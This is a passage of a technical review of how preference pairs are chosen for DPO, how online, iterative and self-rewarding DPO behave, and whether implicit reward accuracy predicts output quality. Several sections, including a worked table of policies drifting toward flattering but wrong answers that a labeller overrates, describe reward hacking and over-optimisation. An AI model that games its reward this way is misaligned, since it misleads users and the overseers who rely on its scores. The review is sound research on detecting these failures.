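The pairs of likely winners had better chosen responses than the DRTS pairs, but DPO training on them improved the policy less than a fifth as much. Across the nine rules, the average gain has a correlation of 0.87 with the gap between chosen and rejected scores and 0.28 with the chosen score alone, as calculated from the table. Taking the best of four responses raised the chosen score above that of random pairs, but it raised the rejected score just as much, and the resulting policy was no better.

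AlpacaEval 2 accounts for much of these averages. Without it, DRTS gained 8.3 points, the Qwen3 pairs 7.7 and random pairs 3.6, so the broad order stays the same. The differences among the top four rules are less reliable. Over five repeat runs, DRTS averaged 11.4 points and DeltaUCB 10.1, both below the figures in the table, and the order of the top four changed with the set of prompts.

A further test limited the responses available to DRTS. DPO gained 11.2 points with responses from all 30 models, 9.0 with those from the five largest and five smallest, and 1.7 with those from only the 15 largest. The pool of large models still had plenty of excellent responses to choose, but it lacked poor ones to reject.

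Good selection also saved labels. Between 5,000 and 10,000 pairs from DRTS or DeltaUCB trained better policies than 60,000 random pairs did.

The advantage of wide gaps depends partly on the loss. Under IPO, random pairs gained 12.3 points and pairs of likely winners gained 12.8, not far behind DRTS at 15.8. But nearly all of that came from AlpacaEval 2. On the other three tests, random pairs gained an average of 2.7 points and pairs of likely winners 1.2, compared with 6.4 for DRTS.

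### Why two excellent responses teach little

At the start of training, DPO gives the same weight to a near-tie as to a lopsided pair, but it teaches the model little useful when both responses are excellent. DPO raises the probability of one response and lowers that of the other, so the effects of features they share, such as correct facts and a clear structure, largely cancel out. The remaining differences are mostly accidental, such as phrasing, and aren't consistent from pair to pair. When the rejected response is bad, the differences include the qualities that make the chosen one good.

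Training on pairs of strong responses can even make a policy worse, because DPO lowers the probability of the rejected response relative to the chosen one even when both are good. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) trained Tulu 3 8B SFT to prefer responses from the 72B Qwen 2.5 model over those from the 32B or 14B model. Both resulting policies were worse than the starting model. During training, the probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses both fell, an effect known as likelihood displacement. Geng and colleagues suspect that this effect is especially harmful when both responses are much better than the policy's own, but they didn't test this explanation separately.

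### Pairs built without a reward model

According to the delta learning hypothesis, a policy can learn from the difference between two responses even if the better one is no better than what the policy already writes. Geng and colleagues first tested this by counting bold section headings. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct used an average of 5.9 per response. Supervised fine-tuning, which makes the example responses more probable, lowered the average to 4.4 when the examples had three headings each. DPO raised it to 81.1 when responses with three headings were preferred to responses with two. Reversing the preference lowered it to 1.1, and pairs with equal numbers of headings left it almost unchanged. The policy had learned to add headings, but it used far more than any example did, which shows that DPO can also exaggerate a feature that was harmless in the data.

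In the main experiment, Geng and colleagues replaced the Tulu 3 preference data. For the original dataset, the Tulu developers had GPT-4o score strong models' responses to 271,000 prompts, and the labelling cost about $10,000. Geng and colleagues kept the prompts but paired responses from two small models of the same family, always marking the larger model's response as preferred. The table gives average scores over 11 benchmarks.

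| Preference data | Average of the model that wrote the chosen responses | Policy's average after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| None (Tulu 3 8B SFT) | – | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 |
| Original Tulu 3 data | – | 63.0 |

The best of the cheap datasets matched the original, although GPT-4o rated its chosen responses 3.98 out of 5 on average and the original's 4.44.

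Geng and colleagues then used GPT-4o to relabel the pairs from the 3B and 1.5B models. Its labels matched the ranking by model size on 80.5% of pairs, so about one label in five changed. The policy trained on GPT-4o's labels averaged 62.9, half a point below the policy trained on the size-based labels. This is the closest available test of whether better labels help when the pairs stay the same, and they did not help here. The two sets of labels probably differed mostly on pairs whose responses were similar in quality, where a wrong label does little harm.

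The labels still have to favor the better responses overall. Training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to prefer its own responses to those of a 3B model from the same family raised its average over eight benchmarks by 0.4 points, while training it on the same pairs with the labels reversed lowered the average by 0.7 points.

A proof for logistic regression, a much simpler model, shows how two weak teachers can improve a stronger student. Each classifier is a direction in a high-dimensional space, and its accuracy depends only on its angle to the correct direction. Suppose the cosine of that angle is 0.6 for the student, 0.3 for the better teacher and 0.1 for the worse one. Copying the better teacher would make the student less accurate. Training the student to prefer the better teacher's labels to the worse one's instead moves it along the difference between the two teachers, which has a component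 of 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 in the correct direction. The difference also contains the teachers' errors, but in a high-dimensional space these are almost at right angles to the student's own errors. The student therefore improves with high probability, even though some labels are wrong, as long as training stops before it fits the teachers' errors.

Melikidze and colleagues credit the method with success in training Olmo 3 and SmolLM3, two open language models from 2025. In their own experiments, the Qwen3 pairs produced the best DPO policy on the UltraFeedback prompts, but a reward model trained on the same pairs gained only 10.0 points on RewardBench 2, compared with 27.8 for one trained on random pairs. Training on pairs that always favor the same model's response can therefore improve a policy without teaching a reward model how to rank responses in general.

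### The quality of the chosen response

Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, reach a different conclusion, that the quality of the chosen response matters most and the quality of the rejected one much less. Their theory starts from two distributions for each prompt, π_w for chosen responses and π_l for rejected ones. If the two responses in a pair are independent draws, A appears as chosen over B with frequency π_w(A)π_l(B), and B over A with frequency π_w(B)π_l(A). The optimal DPO margin is the logarithm of the ratio between these frequencies. The implicit reward is therefore log(π_w/π_l), up to a constant, and the best policy is

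$$\pi_{\mathrm{DPO}}(y|x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\left(\frac{\pi_w(y|x)}{\pi_l(y|x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

In theory, the rejected responses affect DPO only through the ratio of how common a kind of text is among the chosen responses to how common it is among the rejected ones. If a kind of text is already rare among the chosen responses and common among the rejected ones, making it even more common there changes little. Replacing a bad rejected response with a terrible one should therefore have a limited effect. Under the same theory, DPO learns nothing if the chosen and rejected responses have the same distribution.

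Pan and colleagues also argue that the chosen responses set a ceiling on the policy. In their example, β = 1 and the rejected responses come from the reference policy, so the optimal policy reproduces π_w, the distribution of chosen responses. At the values of β that developers normally use, the same formula lets the policy go well beyond that distribution. Suppose a good kind of answer makes up 20% of the reference policy's responses and of the rejected ones, and 30% of the chosen ones. With β = 1, the optimal policy gives it 30% of the time. With β = 0.1, the formula raises the ratio of chosen to rejected probabilities to the tenth power, and the figure is about 98%. This is the same extrapolation that turned three headings into 81, so the formula supports delta learning at least as well as it supports a ceiling.

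A second argument concerns training in which the chosen responses stay fixed while the current policy keeps generating the rejected ones. The gradients of the log-probabilities average to zero over a policy's own samples, so for small β, lowering the probability of the rejected responses has almost no net effect, and DPO approximates supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses. In a test on UltraFeedback prompts, the two methods reached length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 win rates of 37.6% and 35.8%.

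The main experiments used Tulu 3 8B SFT again. Pan and colleagues gave each prompt five responses and used Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 to sort them into tiers. On UltraFeedback prompts, DPO with the best response as chosen and the worst as rejected raised the AlpacaEval win rate from 12.7% to 36.5%. The rate was still 33.6% when the second-best response was rejected instead, but only 25.8% when the fourth-best was chosen over the worst.

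Moving the chosen response down the ranking lowers its reward score and also narrows the gap between it and the rejected response, so further datasets were built to separate the two effects. With the average gap held roughly constant, raising the chosen responses' reward scores by 2 to 3 added 7.1 to 8.7 points to the win rate. With identical chosen responses, widening the gap from 1.34 to 4.51 added 0.8 points to the win rate, and widening it from 1.92 to 3.54 added 1.4.

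Another experiment suggests that the choice of rejected response need not matter much. Pan and colleagues cite work by Khaki and colleagues on RS-DPO, a method that samples several responses and builds pairs from them. Pairing the best response with the worst gave results similar to pairing it with a random one.

"Quality" in the main experiments means the score from a single reward model, which strongly favours elaborate answers, as its RM-Bench results showed. AlpacaEval's judge may have some of the same bias, even after the correction for length. Improving the chosen responses while keeping their gap to the rejected ones constant produced smaller gains on the tests of knowledge, instruction following and maths, between 0.7 and 3.1 points.

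### What to do with close pairs

Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* that about half the pairs in UltraFeedback have ratings less than one point apart. They divided the dataset into three groups by rating gap and trained Llama-3-8B with DPO on 5,000 pairs from each. The policy did worse on AlpacaEval 2 as the gap narrowed.

MixDPO, the method that Pang and colleagues propose, keeps the close pairs that many developers would discard. It first trains with DPO on the clear pairs, from the widest gap to the narrowest, and then uses supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses of the closest 7,387 pairs, about 12% of the total. This avoids training the policy against a rejected response that is also good. Labelling accuracy also matters less for these pairs, because when two responses are almost equally good, either one works as an example.

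For Llama-3-8B, MixDPO raised the length-controlled AlpacaEval win rate from 9.4% with ordinary DPO to 14.4%, but lowered the Arena-Hard win rate from 20.4% to 16.6%. This gain on AlpacaEval depended on moving only the closest pairs to supervised fine-tuning. When Pang and colleagues raised the threshold from 0.5 to 1.5 points, which moved about half the dataset, the AlpacaEval win rate fell to 3.8%, almost the same as the starting model's.

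### Pairs that suit one policy and not another

A reward model gives a pair the same scores regardless of which policy trains on it. *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measures a pair's value for a particular policy by comparing its gradient with the average gradient from a separate set of validation pairs. If the two gradients point the same way, training on the pair should also improve how well the policy ranks the responses in the validation pairs.

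The most useful pairs were in the middle third when ranked by agreement with the validation set. Training on the pairs that agreed least made the policy worse at ranking held-out pairs. Training on those that agreed most caused overfitting, because the policy's margins grew on a minority of pairs and shrank on many others.

Calculating all these gradients is slow, so Zhang and colleagues approximate the measure with two quantities that are faster to compute. The first is the policy's implicit reward margin. The second is the difference between the policy's loss on the pair and the loss of a copy trained on the validation pairs. They keep a pair in the training set if it falls in the middle range on both. The table gives AlpacaEval win rates over the starting model after DPO on 64% of UltraFeedback for the first three policies and 56% for Pythia-410M.

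| Policy | Random pairs | Reward-model filter | Policy-specific filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 75.9% | 83.8% | 87.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 64.1% | 69.4% | 71.5% |
| Pythia-2.8B | 64.0% | 70.9% | 76.0% |
| Pythia-410M | 76.6% | 80.6% | 85.2% |

Policy-specific selection worked best in every case, so the value of a pair depends on the policy. But selecting pairs with the reward model alone, which ignores the policy, still achieved about 70% of the total improvement over random pairs for the two 8B models and about half of it for the smallest model.

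### Which comparisons to pay for

When people supply the labels, generating extra responses costs much less than comparing them. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (Han, Goyal and Ma, 2026) examines how to spend a fixed labelling budget on a large pool of responses. Han, Goyal and Ma prove upper and lower bounds on how far the DPO policy falls short of the best possible policy. Both bounds depend on the choice of pairs through a single matrix, which records how much the labels reveal about each direction in which the policy's parameters could change. The developer picks the pairs that reveal most about the directions that affect the final policy. In tests on film reviews and Anthropic's dialogues, they report that this method needed fewer labels than common rules for choosing pairs.

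Estimation theory can favour close comparisons over wide gaps. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the information one label carries about the margin is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the probability of the preference. This is 0.25 for an even contest and 0.045 for a true margin of 3, where the result is more predictable. Close comparisons are therefore valuable if labels are random draws from the true preference probabilities, the policy can represent the ideal answer and there are enough labels to average out the noise. In ActiveUltraFeedback, each prompt had one pair and one label. The rule that selected the most uncertain comparisons also tended to pick responses from small, erratic models, so its poor result doesn't refute the theory.

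### How far the set-ups explain the disagreements

The studies conflict most on how much the choice of rejected response matters. In ActiveUltraFeedback, removing the weak models from the pool eliminated most of DPO's gain, while Pan and colleagues lost only 2.9 points when they replaced the worst response with the second-best. Both results would make sense if widening the quality gap between the two responses helps only up to a threshold. Geng and colleagues found such a threshold when they trained policies on all 21 possible pairings of seven Qwen 2.5 models. Performance rose with the average gap in GPT-4o's ratings up to about 0.55 points and then levelled off. The pairs of likely winners in ActiveUltraFeedback had an average gap of 0.27 on a similar scale. In the datasets that Pan and colleagues built to separate gap from quality, even the narrowest average gap was 1.34 reward points,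 which under the Bradley-Terry model means that about 79% of labellers would agree with the order. Pan and colleagues were therefore probably comparing gaps that were already large enough for DPO with even wider ones.

The threshold of 0.55 doesn't fit every result. Random pairs in ActiveUltraFeedback had an average gap of 0.96, but training on them produced only a third of the gain from the Qwen3 pairs. Many of the random pairs may have been near-ties despite the high average. Pairs drawn at random from 30 models also differ in many ways, whereas a large and a small model from one family differ in much the same way on every prompt. The consistency of the difference may therefore matter as well as its size, though nobody has varied the two separately.

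The disagreement over chosen responses is harder to explain. Geng and colleagues found that improving the chosen responses helped little once they matched the quality of the policy's own responses. Pan and colleagues, using the same starting model, found steady gains up to the best tier. AlpacaEval was one of 11 benchmarks in the first study and the main measure in the second. To get better chosen responses, Geng and colleagues switched to a larger model for every prompt, while Pan and colleagues picked the response to each prompt that a reward model scored highest. The second method selects for whatever that reward model scores highly, including style. To find out whether the extra gain reflects better answers or a style bias that the reward model shares with the AlpacaEval judge, someone would have to repeat the comparison with human voters or a reward model without that bias.

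A good rule for choosing pairs also doesn't make every labeller safe to use. Labels from a leading reward model degraded Melikidze and colleagues' policies, even though they had 30 models' responses to choose from. None of these studies tested several selection rules with several reward models, so we don't know whether choosing pairs with wide gaps between the two responses would have prevented this.

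## What changes when the reward model keeps labelling during training?

In most of the experiments so far, the reward model finished labelling before DPO began. In online DPO, it keeps labelling new responses as the policy changes. The labels then cover the policy's current outputs, but the policy also has repeated chances to learn whatever the reward model wrongly rewards.

### The training loop

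Online DPO repeats four steps:

1. The current policy writes two or more responses to each prompt in a small batch.
2. The labeller scores or compares the responses.
3. The developer's rule for choosing pairs picks a chosen and a rejected response for each prompt.
4. A DPO update changes the policy, which then answers the next batch.

Iterative DPO runs the same loop in larger steps. The policy responds to thousands of prompts, the reward model labels all the responses, and DPO trains on the whole set before the next round. Developers often replace the reference policy with the latest policy at the start of each round.

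Early versions used a reward model as the labeller. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback*, instead prompted a language model to compare the responses. They gave it each pair in both orders and averaged the two results to cancel any preference for the first or second position.

### How repetition corrects some errors and magnifies others

A theorem about single training steps helps explain why new samples are useful. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Kim, Bai and colleagues, 2025) proves that a DPO step makes a response more probable if it wins its comparisons more often than the policy's implicit reward predicts, and less probable if it wins less often. The step has no effect on a response that appears in no training pair. The theorem treats responses separately, whereas an update to a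 real network also affects similar text.

Suppose a policy starts adding needless summaries to its answers. If an earlier model wrote the training pairs, they may contain no such summaries, so no label discourages them. In online DPO, some of the policy's samples will have a summary and others won't, so the reward model can score the ones with summaries lower. If it scores them higher instead, training makes the summaries more common.

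Kim and colleagues also analyse many rounds of iterative DPO in a simplified model where each response is a single number and the policy's responses are normally distributed. After t rounds, the distance between the mean response and the right answer is β/(β + 2tσ₀²) times its original size, where σ₀² is the starting policy's variance. With β = 2 and σ₀² = 1, half the distance remains after one round and a quarter after three. The variance shrinks by the same fraction, so the responses in later pairs differ less.

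This analysis assumes that the labels follow the true reward. If the labeller aims at a different answer, the same formula takes the policy there instead. The general case follows from the formula for the optimal policy. Each round multiplies a response's probability by an exponential of its score, so if the reference policy is reset every round and the labeller's score r̂ stays fixed,

$$\pi_t(y|x)\;\propto\;\pi_0(y|x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{t\,\hat r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

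Ten rounds therefore have the same effect as one round with β divided by ten. This assumes that labels follow the Bradley-Terry model for r̂ and that each round has enough data to reach its optimum.

The table applies the formula with β = 1 to a policy that gives three kinds of answer. Ordinary answers have a true reward of 0, good answers 1 and flattering but wrong answers −1. The labeller scores the first two correctly but gives the flattering answers 1.5.

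| Rounds | Ordinary | Good | Flattering | Labeller's average score | True average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.0% | 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 13.4% | 80.6% | 6.0% | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| 7 | 0.6% | 74.5% | 24.9% | 1.12 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.0% | 40.0% | 60.0% | 1.30 | −0.20 |

At first, almost all the improvement comes from good answers replacing ordinary ones. Only one answer in a thousand is flattering at the start, so a developer who tested the policy after four rounds would see a large gain and might miss the problem. By the tenth round, the policy is worse than it was at the start, although the average score the labeller gives its answers has risen throughout.

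An imperfect labeller doesn't have to produce this rise and fall. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a labeller that adds the same constant to every score, which does no harm because the ranking stays correct. If the flattering answers in the table had scored 0.9, good answers would still have scored highest and the true average would have kept rising towards 1. Over many rounds, errors on the labeller's highest-scoring responses therefore matter most, even if those responses are rare at first.

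Keeping the original reference policy limits the damage in theory, because the optimum stays the same however long training lasts. It protects less in practice, because DPO can keep widening the margin on consistently labelled pairs beyond what the reward model's scores justify.

### Online labels from weak and strong labellers

Guo and colleagues tested online DPO on summaries of Reddit posts and on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness prompts. They trained PaLM 2-XS on its own responses, which the much larger PaLM 2-L labelled. They also trained PaLM 2-XS with offline DPO on the existing human preference data. Human raters preferred the online policy's response in 59 to 64% of comparisons, depending on the task, and the offline policy's in 4 to 20%. The rest were ties.

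The online policy learned from PaLM 2-L's labels and the offline policy from human labels, so the two methods differed in more than timing. Guo and colleagues then repeated the online runs on Reddit summaries with smaller models as labellers. The table shows the online policy's win rates, as judged by Google's Gemini Pro.

| Labeller | Against the starting model | Against offline DPO |
|---|---|---|
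| PaLM 2-XS | 82.3% | 35.8% |
| PaLM 2-S | 86.9% | 46.7% |
| PaLM 2-L | 95.2% | 82.1% |

All three labellers improved the policy, but only the largest made online DPO better than offline DPO. With the two smaller labellers, fresh responses didn't make up for the weaker labels. Human raters saw a smaller gap for the smallest labeller, scoring its policy 3.41 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.46 for offline DPO. The result also varied with the task and the policy. When PaLM 2-XS labelled helpfulness responses from the larger PaLM 2-S, the online policy beat offline DPO in 59% of comparisons.

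The policy trained by online DPO with a fixed reward model won fewer than 30% of comparisons against the one trained with PaLM 2-L as the labeller. Guo and colleagues suggest that a reward model trained once on older responses becomes less reliable as the policy changes. This reward model may also have been a weaker labeller from the start, and the final win rate is consistent with either explanation.

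Guo and colleagues also showed that a policy can closely follow its labeller's preferences. When they told the labeller, PaLM 2-L, to prefer helpful and short responses, the policy's average response length on the helpfulness task fell from about 120 tokens to 90. Asking for very short responses reduced it to 40. Human quality ratings fell from 4.08 to 3.72 and then 3.26, but stayed above the starting model's 3.19.

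Even with online labelling, DPO uses only the order of the scores and discards the rest of their information. In *Direct Advantage Regression*, He, Zhao and colleagues (2025) report that a language model's numerical scores agree with people more often than its pairwise choices do. Their method uses the scores as weights in supervised fine-tuning, and they report better results than online DPO with AI feedback.

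### WildReward against ArmoRM

Peng and colleagues compared two reward models in the same online loop. They started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and used 20,000 prompts, of which 60% were subjective tasks, 20% maths and 20% commonsense reasoning. The current policy answered each prompt eight times, and the responses that the reward model scored highest and lowest formed the preference pair. For offline DPO, the starting model answered each prompt four times before training.

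The overall average in the table covers all six tests. GPT-4o mini judged AlpacaEval 2.0 and Arena-Hard, and the other four tests cover maths, general knowledge and instruction following.

| Training | Overall average | AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled | Arena-Hard | Average of the other four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.1 | 33.1 | 55.7 | 65.0 |
| Offline DPO, WildReward | 58.6 | 33.8 | 55.4 | 65.6 |
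| Online DPO, ArmoRM | 60.4 | 37.9 | 57.7 | 66.8 |
| Online DPO, WildReward | 62.6 | 41.3 | 63.5 | 67.6 |

ArmoRM scores 90.4% on RewardBench, while the 4- and 8-billion-parameter versions of WildReward score at most 86.0%. Peng and colleagues don't specify, even in the appendix on training, which version labelled the DPO pairs. Either way, WildReward produced the better policy despite its lower RewardBench score. However, both versions of WildReward scored higher than ArmoRM on every other benchmark in the paper.

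Almost three-quarters of WildReward's advantage over ArmoRM came from the two tests scored by a judge model. The ArmoRM policy was ahead by 1.4 points on general knowledge. The results come from one run per setting, so the smaller differences could easily be random.

Peng and colleagues recommend testing reward models with online DPO, since offline DPO produced almost no improvement. If a training method barely changes the policy, a test that uses it could miss a real difference between two reward models. This experiment doesn't show that this happened, because there was no offline run with ArmoRM. The offline runs also chose from fewer responses. If scores are normally distributed, the expected gap between the highest and lowest scores is about 38% wider with eight responses than with four, even if fresh samples add no benefit.

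Offline tests can distinguish between labellers under some conditions. In the Arena experiment, which used offline DPO on the same starting model, the best and worst policies were 44 points apart.

### When responses from other models work better

A policy's own responses aren't always the best training data. In *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice for Direct Preference Optimization*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) trained three models for two rounds on UltraFeedback prompts. In each round, the pairs came either from the current policy or from the UltraFeedback dataset, whose responses other models had written. The same reward model, PairRM, labelled both kinds of pairs. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0.

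| Round 1 pairs | Round 2 pairs | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Zephyr-7B | Phi-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 24.6% | 8.1% | 5.8% |
| Dataset | None | 27.7% | 20.8% | 6.0% |
| Own | None | 34.0% | 13.7% | 4.2% |
| Dataset | Dataset | 27.8% | 23.8% | 6.4% |
| Dataset | Own | 40.6% | 33.3% | 4.9% |
| Own | Dataset | 36.4% | 22.2% | 5.7% |
| Own | Own | 44.5% | 19.2% | 5.6% |

Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had already had preference training, gained most from training on its own responses in both rounds. Zephyr-7B, which had only had supervised fine-tuning, needed a round on the dataset first. Training on its own responses then added 12.5 points, compared with 3.0 from a second round on the dataset. Phi-2 did slightly better with the dataset throughout, but its results changed too little to be strong evidence.

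Sun and colleagues explain this with two stages of training. A weak policy rarely writes a good response, so it first needs varied examples that show what the labeller prefers. Once it can write good responses, it learns more from high-quality pairs. To test this, they trained Zephyr on pairs of Llama-3 responses, which were better on average than the dataset's but less varied. In the first round, training on these pairs added 5.4 points, compared with 12.7 for the dataset. After a first round on the dataset, a second round on the Llama-3 pairs added 8.6 points, compared with 3.0 for another round on the dataset.

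The varied dataset's early advantage could also come from its wider gaps in quality. Samples from one weak policy may all be poor, with little difference in quality for the labeller to detect. The experiment changed both variety and the spread of quality, so it can't show which matters more.

Sun and colleagues choose the training data by having the labeller compare the policy's responses with the dataset's. They recommend training on the policy's responses if these win more than half the comparisons. The policy's responses won 62% of comparisons for the original Llama-3 model, 40% for Zephyr and 23% for Phi-2. Zephyr's share rose to 66% after it was trained on the dataset. Across these three models and two others, the test identified the better data in 14 of 15 cases. The exception was Zephyr after a first round of training on its own responses. Its responses then won 58% of comparisons,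 but training on the dataset produced the larger gain.

The test depends on the labeller's accuracy. If PairRM overrates the policy's style, the test will favour training on the policy's own responses too early, and that training will reinforce the style.

### Evidence of over-optimisation over repeated rounds

Guo and colleagues trained policies to summarise Reddit posts and used Gemini Pro to measure their win rates against the starting model throughout training. Offline DPO's win rate dropped sharply after about 3,500 steps, while online DPO's continued to rise. Repeated labelling by PaLM 2-L caused no visible over-optimisation in this test. However, PaLM 2-L and Gemini Pro are both Google language models and may share biases, such as favouring longer responses. The online policy wrote longer responses, but human raters also preferred its responses to those of a similar length from the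 other policies.

Response length increased in Sun and colleagues' experiment too. A second round on a policy's own responses made Llama-3's and Zephyr's answers 23 to 37% longer on average. With a second round on the dataset, the change in length ranged from an 8% reduction to a 30% increase. Length-controlled win rates still improved, but longer answers are what one would expect if PairRM slightly favours them.

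Kim and colleagues trained Tulu 3 8B SFT for two rounds and report no sign of reward hacking, in which a policy scores well by exploiting faults in the reward. In the first round, they replaced the chosen responses in UltraFeedback with the policy's best samples, as scored by a Skywork reward model. The second round used new samples from the trained policy. The first-round policy beat ordinary DPO in 52.7% of comparisons. The second-round policy beat the first-round policy in 52.1% and ordinary DPO in 58.6%. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the first two win rates imply that the second-round policy should beat ordinary DPO only about 55% of the time, so the figures are probably imprecise by a few points. Two rounds are also too few to rule out later problems, as the worked example shows.

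The closest long-run measurement uses PPO rather than DPO. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) trained a 410-million-parameter policy over four rounds. In each round, the policy wrote new responses, a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model labelled them, and a much smaller reward model trained on those labels provided the reward for PPO. In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the policy's KL divergence from the starting model passed about 200.

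The best results came from training each new reward model on all the labels collected so far and restarting the policy from its original weights every round. The gap between the small reward model and the gold reward narrowed, though most methods gained little after the third round. When the policy instead continued from its latest weights, it over-optimised again in the second round, and its average gold score didn't rise above zero in the third or fourth.

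The usual online DPO loop has neither of these protections, because its labeller stays fixed and its policy continues from the latest weights. The PPO results suggest that developers should check the policy against fresh human labels between rounds and keep earlier versions to return to. The results don't show how quickly DPO would over-optimise, since PPO and DPO update the policy differently and the models tested were tiny.

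The problem also occurs with newer kinds of labeller. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes reinforcement learning on medical questions, in which a model scores each answer against a checklist. On a harder set of medical questions, the gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240, then averaged 28.2% between steps 400 and 600, while the training scorer's rating kept rising, reaching 72%.

### When the policy labels its own responses

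In self-rewarding training, one language model is both the policy and the labeller, so each update to the policy also changes the labeller. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) prompted Llama 2 70B to judge its own responses, trained it with DPO on the resulting pairs, and repeated the process for three rounds. They report that the model improved at following instructions and at judging responses. On AlpacaEval 2.0, it outperformed several established models, including Claude 2 and an early version of GPT-4.

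This can work because recognising a good response is often easier than writing one. Guo and colleagues' smallest labeller, PaLM 2-XS, improved a policy of its own size, which supports this idea, although the labeller didn't change during training. Lee and colleagues' policy also did well over three rounds, using its implicit reward as the labeller.

If judging adds no information beyond what the policy already uses to write, self-rewarding only makes it more confident. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) studies a mathematical version in which the reward is the policy's own log-probability for a response and each round starts with the latest policy as the reference. Putting this reward into the formula for the optimal policy gives

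$$\pi_{t+1}(y|x)\;\propto\;\pi_t(y|x)\exp\!\left(\frac{\log\pi_t(y|x)}{\beta}\right)=\pi_t(y|x)^{\,1+1/\beta}$$

If β = 1 and the policy starts by giving one answer 60% of the time and another 40%, the first answer's share rises to 69%, 84% and then 96% over three successive rounds. This helps if the more common answer is right, but if it's wrong, the policy ends up giving the wrong answer almost every time.

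Prompting the model to judge can add information, but the judge also has to improve as the policy does. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a judge that stops improving limits the quality of the feedback and leads to reward hacking. The survey describes one response, Meta-Rewarding, in which the model also evaluates its own judgements and DPO trains it to prefer the better ones. Meta-Rewarding also corrects separately for length bias, since a model that favours long answers could also give high ratings to judgements that reward them.

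Mathematics is a harder test because one error can make a fluent solution wrong. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) reports that earlier self-rewarding methods performed poorly on mathematics. In its method, the model compares possible next steps in a solution, and these comparisons are used as preference pairs. The model can therefore reject a faulty step before judging the whole answer.

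## Does the accuracy of a DPO policy's own implicit reward predict its behaviour?

In theory, a DPO policy maximises the RLHF objective if its implicit reward, β log(π_θ/π_ref), matches the true reward for every possible response. One might therefore expect a policy whose implicit reward ranks more test pairs correctly to write better responses.

Accuracy on test pairs is a much weaker condition. It doesn't measure the size of the gap between two rewards, and it covers only the responses in the test set, which the policy usually didn't generate.

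### How a policy can rank well and write badly

The table gives two invented examples with β = 0.1. In both, the implicit reward correctly ranks the chosen response above the rejected one.

| Example | Response | Reference probability | Policy probability | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare good answer | Chosen | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.07 |
| | Rejected | 0.1 | 0.08 | −0.02 |
| Both answers decline | Chosen | 0.10 | 0.02 | −0.16 |
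| | Rejected | 0.10 | 0.001 | −0.46 |

In the example of the rare good answer, training has doubled the probability of the chosen response and cut that of the rejected one by a fifth. The policy still produces the rejected response 40 times as often as the chosen one, down from 100 times as often before training.

In the other example, the two responses together start with 20% of the policy's probability and end with 2.1%. The probability they lost has gone to responses that nobody compared, which could be better or worse than either. The DPO loss depends only on how the ratio between the two probabilities changes, so it would be the same if the chosen response had risen to 19% and the rejected one had fallen to 0.95%.

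In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) give an extreme example of a policy that ranks answers accurately but rarely writes a good one. They trained Pythia-1B on pairs of routes through a network of points. The chosen route was a Hamiltonian cycle, which visits every point once and returns to the start, and the rejected route was not. The implicit reward ranked 99.3% of the test pairs correctly, slightly more than the 98.0% for a separately trained reward model. Yet the policy didn't write a single correct cycle, even for the networks in its training data.

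They also prove that this outcome is mathematically possible. An implicit reward can score every correct response at least δ above every incorrect one while the total probability of correct responses grows by a factor of at most exp(δ/β). With δ = 0.3 and β = 0.1, that factor is about 20. If the reference policy produces a correct answer once in a billion attempts, the trained policy may produce one only about 20 times in a billion, even though its implicit reward ranks every pair correctly.

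Finding Hamiltonian cycles is an unusual task because checking a route is easy but finding one is very hard. When the reference policy already writes good answers fairly often, a similar change in the odds can improve its responses noticeably. For example, if it gives a good answer 20% of the time, multiplying the odds by 20 raises that to 83%.

### DPO seldom reverses the reference policy's order

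Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, studied a policy's ranking accuracy, which is how often it gives the chosen response a higher probability than the rejected one. Unlike the accuracy of the implicit reward, ranking accuracy doesn't depend on the reference policy's probabilities. In the example of the rare good answer, the implicit reward ranks the pair correctly but the policy's own probabilities do not. Chen and colleagues consider ranking accuracy more important in practice, because developers sample responses from the policy and not from its ratio to the reference.

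Most of the preference-trained models Chen and colleagues tested had a ranking accuracy below 60% on common preference datasets. On the validation pairs of one dataset, AlpacaFarm, four 7-billion-parameter chat models scored between 40% and 42%. Two of them, Zephyr and Tulu 2, were trained with DPO. Length partly explains why these figures are below 50%. People often prefer the longer response, and every additional token lowers a response's total probability. Dividing each log-probability by the length of the response raised the same models' scores to 53% or 54%.

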